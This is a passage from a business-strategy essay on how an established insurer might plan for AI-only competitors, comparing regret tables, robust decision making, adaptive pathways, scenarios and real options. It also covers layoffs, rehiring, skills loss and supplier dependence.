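The best argument for using probabilities is that every choice implies some odds anyway. If staging would work as designed, a board that rebuilds now is acting as if an early arrival were more than 62% likely. If it states that figure, others can challenge it. Minimax regret also gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one. If the chance of an early arrival fell to one in 1,000, the regrets in the table would stay the same, and an insurer with late triggers that followed minimax regret would still rebuild.

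Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) make the best case against standard decision analysis, which weights each outcome by its probability, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the research organisation RAND. They accept that it is the only logically consistent method when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can know the odds of the events that will shape the distant future, and that asking more experts doesn't help because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. People also tend to choose odds that support what they already want. For example, a technology chief who wants to rebuild could put the probability at 65% to justify doing so.

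Another objection is that a company lives through only one future. If the insurer holds, its expected loss is $72 million, but that average doesn't protect it from the early case, which would cost it $300 million and bankrupt it. Defenders of probabilities have a good answer, which is to keep using the odds but count bankruptcy as much worse than the money lost.

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Lempert and colleagues use probabilities only at the end, when few uncertainties still matter. They look for a robust plan, identify the futures in which it fails, and then ask how likely those futures would have to be before another plan became better. The 62% calculation works the same way. Lempert and colleagues say their method is consistent with the standard theory but reverses its usual practice.

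This is probably the best approach for a company too. Its leaders may never agree whether the chance of an early arrival is 9% or 13%, but they can probably agree that it is below 31%. Where the two rules lead to different choices, the leaders should also look for a way to remove the conflict. Here, repairing the triggers would cost far less than rebuilding the company too soon.

### How the list of plans changes the answer

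Minimax regret has a stranger weakness. Adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins.

Suppose the triggers work, and an executive proposes buying a start-up that is building an AI-only insurer. The purchase would break even in the early case, lose 120 in the middle and lose 200 in the late case. The best possible result in the early case is now 0 instead of −80, so every other plan's early regret rises by 80:

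| Plan | Early regret | Middle regret | Late regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 300 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Rebuild now | 80 | 40 | 110 | 110 |
| Stage the investment | 130 | 0 | 10 | 130 |
| Buy the start-up | 0 | 60 | 180 | 180 |

Rebuilding now beats staging, although the original plans and their expected results haven't changed. The purchase has the worst expected result, at −160. An executive who wanted to rebuild could therefore add the purchase to the list just to make staging look worse.

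Lempert and colleagues mention several problems that Savage described with his own rule. One is that members of a group can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to each future.

To guard against this, the board should list only plans it could carry out. If the start-up isn't for sale, or would cost twice as much, buying it doesn't belong in the table. The leaders can also repeat the calculation, leaving out a different plan each time, and distrust any plan that wins only because a doubtful one is in the table. But if the purchase is realistic, the higher regret shows that the company has a much better way to prepare for an early date than the board had considered. Perhaps staging could include an agreement to buy the start-up later at a fixed price.

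### Searching for futures that break a plan

Three plans and three dates fit in a small table. A real insurer also has to think about how many customers would leave for a lower price, what AI will cost and how long a rebuild would take. *Robust decision making*, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed, uses a computer to test plans against many combinations of these uncertainties:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties outside the company's control, the measures of success and how they affect one another.
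2. Build a simple model and run it for hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. Choose a plan with low regret in most of them.
4. Have the computer search for futures in which that plan fails.
5. Change the plan to deal with those failures, and test it again.
6. Work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. Every plan with policies fixed in advance failed in some futures. A plan with ten-year targets for pollution per unit of economic output did better, but a computer search found a future where it failed badly, in which reducing pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past.

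They then added a "safety valve" that relaxed the targets if meeting them would cost more than 1% of economic output a year. The new plan had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. To reject it, a policymaker would have to consider each of those 51 futures nearly ten times as likely as any of the others, which would raise their combined probability from about 2% to about 19%. When the researchers allowed for a technological surprise that a group of experts had suggested, a policymaker would have to consider the high-regret futures only five times as likely, rather than about ten, to reject the plan.

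The researchers acknowledged that their model was too simple to guide real policy. But they designed the best plan only after seeing how the others failed, which shows why a company shouldn't treat its first list of plans as final.

An insurer could do a modest version in a spreadsheet. Ten values for each of four uncertainties would give 10,000 futures. The insurer might find, for example, that staging fails mainly when the rival arrives early and the insurer takes more than two years to launch its own product. The leaders would then know to work on launching faster. The method is worth the effort for a large decision with many uncertainties that affect one another, but it can miss a future that nobody thought to include.

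### Finding out when each action stops being enough

Robust decision making is good at finding weaknesses in a plan. A staged plan also needs an order for its investments and a date by which to decide on each. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for setting both, developed in a study of water management in the Netherlands.

Planners begin by defining success, such as no floods and enough fresh water for 100 years. For each possible action, they estimate when it would stop being enough in different futures, which they call its "sell-by date". They then draw something like a metro map, with each action as a line and transfer stations where they can switch to another. From the map, they choose a few preferred routes, decide which actions to start now, and set triggers for the rest.

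The dates only have to be roughly right. In the Dutch example, the existing plan would probably last about 30 years, and improvements could add about ten more. The map also shows when one choice rules out another. If the Dutch dealt with rising seas by installing bigger pumps and keeping a large lake at its current level, they couldn't also raise the lake to store more fresh water. Similarly, an insurer that signed a ten-year contract to outsource its claims could rule out using agents for them.

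Planners have used this kind of approach for years in London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100. The plan is based on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The agency checks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the flood defences every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains.

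The largest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that protects London from high tides. Planners could improve it, add places to store floodwater, or build a new barrier with or without locks for ships, according to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021). They don't have to choose yet. Frequent closures are one sign that the current barrier is reaching its limit. Brand and Haigh explain that it should close no more than 50 times a year on average, to leave enough time for maintenance.

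The planning dates for London's flood defences have changed, some later and others earlier. Engineers now expect the Thames Barrier to last until 2070, four decades longer than they originally thought, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* But according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, after its first full review the agency brought forward the deadline for choosing a replacement from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for raising the defences upstream from 2065 to 2050. The agency also found that planning the downstream upgrades would take ten to 15 years instead of five.

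Even this plan may set its decision date too late. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). This is a second-hand account of anonymous claims, and the Environment Agency's published plan has a replacement working in 2070, 30 years after a decision in 2040. But if the officials are right and the work takes that long, London would need to decide between 2020 and 2030.

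A company can make the same mistake by watching its rivals closely but never checking how long its own actions take. If the insurer's 18-month launch takes three years, every trigger based on the old figure will fire 18 months late. Each review should therefore update the company's estimates of its own lead times as well as the arrival date.

Pathways suit investments that a company can make one after another over several years. They are less useful for a decision that can't be split into steps, such as whether to sell the business.

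### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Companies that don't want to start again with a new strategy can use assumption-based planning, which the US Army has used, to find the assumptions that could ruin their existing plan if they proved wrong. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps: list the plan's assumptions, pick out those that are both essential and vulnerable, choose signposts that would show one of these was failing, take "shaping" actions to keep them true, and take "hedging" actions in case they fail anyway.

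Suppose the home insurer plans to hold, and its leaders find that the plan assumes human brokers will keep recommending its policies. The assumption is essential because brokers bring in most of the insurer's customers, and vulnerable because a cheaper rival could offer them a higher commission. A good signpost would be the share of brokers who also sell a new rival's policies. The insurer could shape the outcome by paying brokers more for customers who renew. It could hedge by building a small direct-sales business that it could expand if the brokers left.

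The method doesn't require a model or probabilities, and a management team could try it in a day. It is the best choice for leaders who have a plan and little time. But it doesn't compare plans, and a group that has worked together for years may not notice an assumption they all share. An outsider, perhaps a broker or a former regulator, could help them notice it.

### Getting managers to imagine more than one future

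A plan for an early date is no use if managers can't imagine AI-only firms arriving that soon. The oil company Shell faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when most of the industry expected cheap, plentiful oil to continue. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, described what his team did in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles.

Wack thought most scenarios were useless because they only listed uncertainties that managers already knew about. His team at Shell began by separating what was still uncertain from what past events had already made inevitable. He compared the inevitable events to the floods that are sure to follow downstream within days of heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges. The team studied the oil-exporting countries and realised some had little reason to keep pumping more oil, since they couldn't spend the extra income. Shell's managers therefore considered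 a sharp rise in prices before the oil crisis of 1973. Lempert and colleagues also credit scenarios with helping Shell respond faster when prices collapsed in the 1980s.

A typical exercise starts with a decision, such as whether to build a factory. The group lists the forces that could affect the decision, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and uses the top few to write three or four stories. It then tests the decision in each story. For the home insurer, existing policies and the years left on its software contracts are fixed. It is uncertain whether customers will trust an insurer without staff and how soon a regulator will license one.

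Scenarios are most useful when managers can picture only one future. They are less useful for ranking plans, and a small set can easily leave out the future that matters. Research cited by Lempert and colleagues also suggests that people prefer stories with a single dramatic event to stories of slow change. That preference is a problem when planning for AI-only firms, because BCG's imagined insurer appears overnight, while a real one might take a few percent of the market each year. In January 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East argued that scenario planning is seldom enough without monitoring and strategies that can adapt.

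Scenarios have had the most visible use of these methods in work on AI timelines. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow the same rapid advance. Lempert and colleagues compare a single scenario to a one-legged stool, and their criticism would apply to a company that read only *AI 2027*. The insurer could use *AI 2027* for the early case and the history written from 2041, in which the first automated corporations appear in 2032, for the middle case. It would have to write its own late case. Neither story tests a company's plans, so the leaders would still need a regret table or something similar.

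### What waiting is worth, and when it loses the lead

Staging lets a company learn before it spends most of the money. Economists estimate what this is worth using a method called real options. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. A company that can postpone an investment has a similar right.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain the idea with an invented factory. It costs $1,600 to build and makes one product a year forever, with no running costs. The product sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and then stay there. The company discounts future money at 10% a year, so it divides next year's income by 1.1 to get its value today.

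If the company builds now, its expected income is worth $2,200, so it makes $600. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen. In that case its income will be worth $3,300 when it builds:

0.5 × (3,300 − 1,600) ÷ 1.1 = $773

Building now would be profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more because the company avoids building a factory just before the price falls. The same reasoning supports the insurer's $3 million trial. The trial may lose money, but it gives the insurer the chance to make a much larger investment later, when it knows more.

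Waiting has this value only if the investment is hard to reverse, the company can still make it later, and useful information will arrive in the meantime. Calculating the value also requires probabilities, which will draw objections from everyone who opposes using them under deep uncertainty. The calculation works best for a particular project with fairly predictable costs, such as replacing a claims system, and worst for the future of the whole company.

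The main objection to waiting is that a competitor may move first. Dixit and Pindyck acknowledged that a company sometimes has to invest quickly to keep rivals out. The home insurer's leaders can test how much this matters. Suppose that rebuilding now would give the insurer a lead worth an extra L million dollars if the AI-only rival arrives by 2036, and nothing otherwise. The leaders put the chance of that at 36%. Rebuilding has an expected result 70 worse than staging, so the lead changes the decision only if:

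0.36 × L > 70, or L > 195

Under minimax regret, a much smaller lead would be enough to favour rebuilding. Staging's regret in the early case becomes 50 + L, while rebuilding's largest regret stays at 110, so the threshold is $60 million. If the leaders think the lead is worth about $100 million, the two rules favour different plans, and the leaders should estimate its value more carefully before debating anything else.

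An early lead is often worth less than pioneers hope. In a 1993 study of consumer products, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that almost half of the companies that created a market later failed. The companies that led those markets in their early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. AI markets may move much faster, but if an insurer rebuilt around today's agents, a rival might still be able to rent better ones for less two years later.

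Some advantages do take years to copy, such as a licence in every state or a long record of claims that agents have handled. The insurer can start on these early without rebuilding everything else. Staging should mean starting slow work now and postponing work that is expensive but easy to do later. It can also become an excuse, and Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so they can put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else.

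Not everyone wants a robust plan. A founder with little to lose may care more about the one future where an AI-only insurer becomes enormously valuable than about doing acceptably in all the others, so betting everything on an early date could be sensible. That bet would be much harder to defend at an established insurer, whose customers expect it to pay claims for decades.

### Which method to use

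| Method | What it needs | When to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret table | A few plans, a few futures and rough estimates of the results | One board decision with no agreed odds | The answer depends on which plans are listed |
| Robust decision making | A model, an analyst and probably several weeks | A large decision with many connected uncertainties | It can't test a future that nobody included |
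| Adaptive pathways | A clear definition of success and a realistic time for each action | Investments that can follow one another | Decision dates can be too late |
| Assumption-based planning | An existing plan and a frank discussion | Leaders have a plan and little time | It doesn't compare plans |
| Scenarios | Managers who are willing to question their expectations | Everybody expects the same future | A few stories can't rank plans |
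| Real options | Odds, costs and expected income | One expensive project that can wait | It needs reliable odds, and simple versions ignore rivals |

There is little evidence that any of these methods leads to better results. Haasnoot and colleagues quote a warning by Dewar's team that nothing a planner does in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years proves little without a competing plan to compare it with. A company can't go back and try another plan over the same years, so it should choose a method based mostly on its cost and whether it could change the decision.

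A company with only one day could look for weak assumptions in the morning and draw up a regret table in the afternoon. If one plan does best under every set of odds the leaders find believable, they can stop there. If the best plan changes when they adjust a single figure, such as how late the triggers fire, they should study that figure for the next few weeks before they pay anyone to build a model.

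## Preparing the business, and how preparation goes wrong

A company needs a realistic idea of how much business an AI-only rival could take, whichever planning method it uses. BCG argued that such firms would have lower costs, serve customers at any hour and change faster than firms with employees. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* that they could also copy whole teams and merge what the copies learn. These advantages would matter far more in some businesses than in others.

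### How much cheaper a rival could be

BCG's imaginary insurer offers premiums 50% lower than its rivals'. Getting rid of staff can't explain a cut that large. As a rough example, an insurer might pay out $70 of every $100 in premiums as claims, spend $27 on expenses and keep $3 as profit. A rival with no expenses could charge $73 and make the same profit. To charge $50, it would also have to pay $23 less in claims, a cut of about a third.

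The actual ratios are slightly more favourable to BCG's scenario. NAIC's *P&C, Title, and Life Industry Snapshots* (2026), from the association of US state insurance regulators, covers property and casualty insurers, which insure homes, cars and businesses. In 2025 they paid out $57.60 of every $100 as claims and spent $34.80 on handling those claims and on everything else. That year was lucky because unusually few hurricanes reached the US, according to Carrier Management (2026). In 2023 they paid out $66.40 as claims, but their expenses were also $34.80.

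| Business, per $100 of price | Claims or bought-in costs | Staff and other expenses | What remains | Largest possible price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer in the rough example | 70 | 27 | 3 | 30% |
| US property and casualty, 2025 | 57.6 | 34.8 | 7.6 | 42% |
| US property and casualty, 2023 | 66.4 | 34.8 | −1.2 | 34% |
| US health insurance, 2025 | 90.3 | 10.3 | −0.6 | 10% |
| US title insurance, 2025 | 4.3 | 98.5 | −2.8 | 96% |
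| Online bookkeeping (invented) | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% |

The last column assumes a rival with no expenses and no profit. To halve its premiums, such a rival in property insurance would still have had to pay 13% less in claims in 2025, or 25% less in 2023. It could do this by catching more fraud, refusing valid claims or accepting only the safest customers. The last option would make cover cheaper only for those customers.

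A real rival would also have to pay for AI, taxes on premiums and perhaps brokers' commissions, so the earlier example of an insurer with three employees, which could charge $14.40 less per $100, is a better guide than BCG's 50%. Expenses took almost the same share in the first half of 2026, $34.60 per $100, according to NAIC's *P&C, Title, Life, and Health Industry Snapshots* (2026).

Title insurance, which protects buyers against faults in the legal ownership of a property, is much more exposed. Hardly any of the premium goes to claims, and much of the rest pays for record searches and the agents who sell the policies. Health insurers are the least exposed of the three, because nearly all their money goes to hospitals and doctors.

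A labour-heavy digital service looks more like title insurance. The invented bookkeeping service spends $80 on staff and other expenses. If AI could replace that spending for $15, a rival could charge $35 and still make a $10 profit. If the AI cost $50, the rival would have to charge $70 to make the same profit.

Experts disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. BCG wrote that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold a year. But Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, has said that AI still costs far more than human labour (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Both could be right, since companies tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper. Established insurers have yet to show large savings. Carrier Management reports that their expenses rose by about 0.6 percentage points as a share of premiums in 2025.

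### Service, speed and copying

BCG reported that some AI-first insurers had cut claims processing time more than 50-fold. Faster service can increase sales. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), Fang, Yuan and colleagues ran randomised trials on an online shopping platform with millions of users and products. AI raised sales by up to 16.3% on some tasks and had no measurable effect on others, and customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings. The gains depended on how well the company had done each task before. An established company with good service therefore has less to fear from AI-only firms, and one with poor service can add the same tools itself.

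Round-the-clock service can also get worse, as it did at the payments company Klarna. Klarna cut its headcount from 5,500 to 3,400 and said AI could do all the jobs people do, but complaints increased and it began hiring people again, according to Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026).

The evidence that changing quickly gives a firm an advantage is weaker. BCG imagined a firm that sets its strategy weekly and carries it out without resistance. Bohnsack and de Wet expect "synthetic competition", in which AI-led firms respond to one another at machine speed. But speed helps only if the decisions are good. GutCheck's agent made six price changes in 12 hours and gained nothing from them. Rate filings also limit how often a home insurer can change its prices.

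Patel's argument is about a more distant kind of AI that can do almost anything a person can. A company with one outstanding engineer could then have a million copies of that engineer, and a central AI could absorb what every copy learned from customers. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Copying an AI is already possible, although the copies share the same faults. Merging what the copies learn is much less developed.

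Patel also pointed out that the AI managers would know everything about the firm while its shareholders knew almost nothing, so the shareholders could hardly tell whether the managers were serving them. He expects industry-specific knowledge and data to become the main protection against competitors if labour stops being scarce. A home insurer should therefore be careful about giving a software supplier the right to train AI on its claims records.

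Today's start-ups show some of these advantages in practice, though they are still a long way from having no employees. According to *AI-Native Firms*, start-ups built around AI are 25% smaller than similar start-ups and employ roughly 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers, yet investors value them about as highly. A study of nearly 95,000 US start-ups, described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, similarly found that generative AI lets them reach milestones with fewer workers.

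### BCG's three recommendations

BCG advised established companies to become AI-first, build on human strengths and supply what AI-only firms lack. BCG sells advice on this kind of transformation, so leaders should ask whether each recommendation would be worth following even if AI-only rivals never arrived.

Becoming AI-first has the best evidence. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received AI models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practices, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

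The first group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. It wanted 39.5% less outside investment but just as much labour. Most of the extra revenue went to the top tenth of firms, so a typical company should expect a smaller gain. Start-ups also have few old systems to replace. One went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, but that is weak evidence of what an insurer with millions of policies could achieve.

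Larger companies have seen smaller gains. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a study which found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% at firms in the EU and US, mostly large ones. If the hypothetical home insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and spends $200 million on staff, a 4% gain would save about $7.7 million a year. At that rate, a $100 million rebuild would take 13 years to pay for itself. A $3 million project that achieved only a tenth of the saving would take about four years. Becoming AI-first one process at a time can therefore pay off even if no AI-only rival appears, but rebuilding everything probably pays off only if one does.

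The saving doesn't have to come from job cuts. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of the companies that had tried autonomous technology, 80% had cut staff, but those with high returns had done so about as often as those with low returns. The best results came from making employees more productive. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals using AI did as well on product ideas as teams without it.

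BCG's second recommendation is to build on people's taste, imagination, empathy and presence, which means paying for training and for staff that rivals don't have. Ford, for example, hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly to train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. By June 2026, Ford had risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality (Rogelberg).

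Ford also credits AI for the improvement, including cameras that check parts in 33 plants, so nobody can tell how much the engineers contributed. But their expertise was valuable whether or not an AI-only carmaker ever appeared. A home insurer's equivalent might be experienced people who visit customers after a serious fire. The insurer can test the value of these visits by checking whether those customers renew more often. BCG itself warned that such human advantages may not last.

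The third recommendation is to sell AI-only firms what they can't provide themselves, such as warehouses, personal relationships or a trusted name. Medvi, which bought its medical and shipping services from two other companies, shows that firms with tiny payrolls will pay for such help. Physical services are the safest choice because a company can also sell them to human-run firms, whereas a guarantee for AI-only insurers would earn nothing if no such insurers appeared.

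A guarantee is also riskier than it looks. Suppose the home insurer charges an AI-only firm $3 million a year to guarantee its policies, and the firm has a 5% chance each year of failing with $40 million in unpaid claims. The insurer expects to make $1 million a year, but a single failure would cost it more than 13 years of fees.

### A first year of preparation

The case for investing in stages still leaves open what to do first. A home insurer could use its first year like this:

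1. **Months one and two: review exposure.** Divide each product's price into claims, staff, other expenses and profit, as in the table above. Then compare this with the earlier list of tasks that still need a person. Products with high staff costs and few such tasks are the most exposed.
2. **Months two to eight: rebuild one process from end to end.** Settling small claims is a good choice because the insurer handles many of them and can correct mistakes cheaply. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* recommends redesigning roles and approvals as well as software, and giving every agent a named human owner, limited access and a full log. The agents should start with small tasks that people approve and can reverse.
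3. **Months six to eleven: run a small AI copy of the business.** Petersson's "shadow copy" should cover one product from quote to claim, using past cases. The insurer should send it hundreds of requests at once, because Andon's purchasing agent failed under exactly that pressure.
4. **All year: shorten new commitments.** Ask for a way out of each new lease, outsourcing deal and software contract.
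5. **Month twelve: hold a board review.** The board sets the date at the start of the year. It then updates the odds, the triggers and the time each action takes, and decides whether to expand, change or stop each project.

Rebuilding a process can easily move a bottleneck instead of removing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that ordered its software developers to double their output with AI. The target eventually became achievable, but how much work people could review became the new limit. If an insurer's agents prepare 300 claim decisions a day and its staff can check only 120, the queue grows by 180 a day. The insurer could have people check every large claim and only a sample of small ones.

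The shadow copy gives leaders better evidence than other people's guesses. In June 2026 Petersson estimated that AI could already run a vending business, and might run something like Walmart in two years and manage health care in five (Lichtenberg). He sells technology for AI-run businesses, and his estimates were mostly about capability. An insurer that runs the same test every six months can see how quickly failures are declining in its own work.

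Short contracts usually cost more, so leaders need a way to decide when they are worth it. Suppose an insurer can sign a five-year software contract at $2 million a year, or one at $2.2 million a year with the right to leave after two years. The flexible contract costs $1 million more if the insurer stays for all five years, but saves $5.6 million if the insurer leaves after two. The flexible contract is the better choice if the chance of leaving is more than about 15%.

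### Cutting staff and hiring them back

The best-documented mistake is to cut jobs before AI can do them. In February 2026 Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals whose companies had made layoffs in the past year. Of the companies that had made AI-led cuts, 35.6% had already rehired for more than half of the roles, and 32.9% had lost critical skills. More than half found that the AI needed more human oversight than they had expected.

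Careerminds helps laid-off workers find jobs and sells workforce planning software, so these results suit its business. It states in one headline that 75% of organisations found the cuts cost more than they saved, but the share in its own figures is 30.9%, with another 42.4% breaking even. In *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, Stan (2026) reports that Forrester estimated that 55% of employers regretted AI layoffs, and that it expected companies to reverse half of those layoffs, often by hiring offshore or at lower pay.

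Employment records suggest that far fewer people get their jobs back. The data company Visier looked at 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers returned to the same employer. That rate had risen only slightly since 2018 (Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025)). The measures differ, because a company can refill a role with somebody new. But another survey, by the testing company SHL, is hard to believe. In it, nearly one in five American workers said an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back (SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026)). An Associated Press article about such rehiring concludes that nobody really knows how common it is (Bussewitz, 2026).

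Companies often overlook work that isn't in anyone's job description, such as calming an angry customer or knowing which records are wrong. An early warning is that the remaining staff spend more hours correcting the AI. The home insurer could keep its claims team until the agents have handled three months of work, including a major storm, without those hours rising.

### Projects that drift until somebody cancels them

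In June 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear benefits. That deadline is still a year away. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real product, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). Forrester also found that three-quarters of business leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used them for much beyond chatbots.

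Cancelling a small trial on its review date can be a sign of good management. The expensive failures are projects that continue because nobody can show whether they work. Leaders can usually spot these in the first month, because nobody can say what the process cost before it used agents. Another warning sign is a supplier that won't show a log of how often people stepped in.

### Running out of experienced people

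Companies that stop hiring juniors save money immediately, but *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that several years without hiring them leave a firm short of people with mature judgement, because junior jobs are where future experts learn. Entry-level job postings on the site Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

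This is still mainly a prediction, since the cuts are too recent to have caused many shortages. The closest warning comes from Ford, whose head of vehicle hardware engineering admitted that the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Ford had to recruit former employees and people from its suppliers. IBM, which is tripling its entry-level hiring, expects companies that stop hiring at that level to run short of mid-level managers (Fortune (2026)). Its head of human resources thinks the supply could run out within three to five years.

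In an invented example, the home insurer hires 20 trainees a year, and five of each group become senior adjusters after eight years. If it stops hiring for three years from 2027, it will have 15 fewer senior adjusters by 2037, one year before its median date for an AI-only rival. It wouldn't notice the shortage until 2035. To get an earlier warning, it could test once a year how many of its people can settle a difficult claim without AI. If that number is falling faster than its AI agents are improving, the insurer should hire more trainees.

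### Depending on one supplier, or on people who can't act

There is less evidence about dependence on a single AI supplier. The Digital Data Design Institute warns that a company that commits too early may be tied to the wrong platform within a year. If an insurer that relied on one supplier spent $5 of every $100 in premiums on that supplier's AI and the price doubled, it would lose another $5, most of the $7.60 per $100 that property insurers had left in 2025.

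The insurer can already detect this problem by running its 100 standard claims through a second company's model each quarter. It should record the accuracy, cost and number of days switching would take. If the number of days keeps rising, the insurer is becoming more dependent, even if it has never had an outage or a price increase.

A company can also fail to respond to a threat because the people who notice it have no authority. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens with AI, but executives and staff clearly see different things. In a Great Place to Work survey of nearly 4,000 workers, 82% of executives said their company provided AI tools that helped people do their jobs better, compared with 38% of employees who don't manage anyone (Angelo). An executive who doesn't see what staff see could easily miss both a failing project and a successful one.

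A simple rehearsal would expose the problem. The board could give the head of pricing invented quotes that cross the 10% threshold and measure how long the company takes to start work. If the head of pricing has to ask for another meeting or a new budget, the trigger isn't ready.

### What leaders owe employees

Keeping a company's options open can mean passing the uncertainty on to its staff. A software supplier can charge more for a shorter contract, but most employees can't, and they have mortgages to pay and careers to plan. Leaders who don't know when AI-only rivals will arrive shouldn't promise that every job is safe or tell people their jobs will certainly disappear. They can say which events would lead to job changes, how much notice people would get and what help the company would offer.

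Such honesty may lead a few of the best people to leave, as some executives will fear, but employees already read about AI layoffs and may assume the worst if the company says nothing. A company that plans early can also make a specific promise. The earlier price trigger left the insurer six and a half months to spare, so it could give six months' notice of any job cuts and still respond in time.

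Companies could also move more people into other jobs. In the Careerminds survey, 55.1% of companies had never formally considered retraining or redeployment, although about half thought up to a quarter of the people they laid off could have moved to another role. Replaced workers' conditions for returning suggest what they lacked the first time. In SHL's survey, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about job security and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. Among Americans, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement.

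Employees also have a claim to some of the gains. Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers union, argues that workers should share in the money carmakers save through automation (Rogelberg). Sharing the gains is also practical, because staff know where the agents fail and which tasks nobody has written down, and they have little reason to reveal this if it only helps the company replace them.

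### Whether society should want AI-only firms

BCG asked whether society should want AI-only firms at all, and worried about job losses, loss of control and growing inequality. It also saw strong pressure to create them anyway, from competition between companies and between countries.

The technology consultant Daniel Miessler argues that every company's ideal number of employees is zero. In *'The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the economist Alex Imas calls this "trivially true" for a single business, but points out that if nobody worked, nobody could afford to buy anything.

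Companies won't solve this problem by themselves, because each firm gains by cutting jobs even if all of them end up with poorer customers. In an invented example, a firm stops paying $10 million in wages to workers who had spent a thousandth of their pay on its products. The firm loses only $10,000 in sales, and other businesses lose the rest of what those workers would have spent.

Imas's objection is weaker if the savings reach people in another way. Lower prices would leave customers with more to spend, and governments could tax the profits and redistribute the money. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper AI to increase demand so much that it creates jobs (Angelo). So far, AI's effect on employment seems slightly negative. In a global survey by S&P Global, the share of firms reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was five percentage points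 higher than the share reporting an increase.

Control is harder to restore than income. If Patel is right that owners would understand almost nothing about their own AI-only firms, regulators would probably understand even less. Society could also lose knowledge. *The Capability Transfer* describes a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people rely so heavily on AI advice that they stop producing the general knowledge everyone depends on. The model shows only that this is possible.

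A leader who thinks AI-only firms would be bad for society can still rebuild a claims process, train staff and watch for rivals, because none of these steps makes such firms more likely. Guaranteeing an AI-only insurer's policies, however, would help that firm overcome one of its largest obstacles. A board should decide whether it wants these firms to succeed before it accepts payment to vouch for them.
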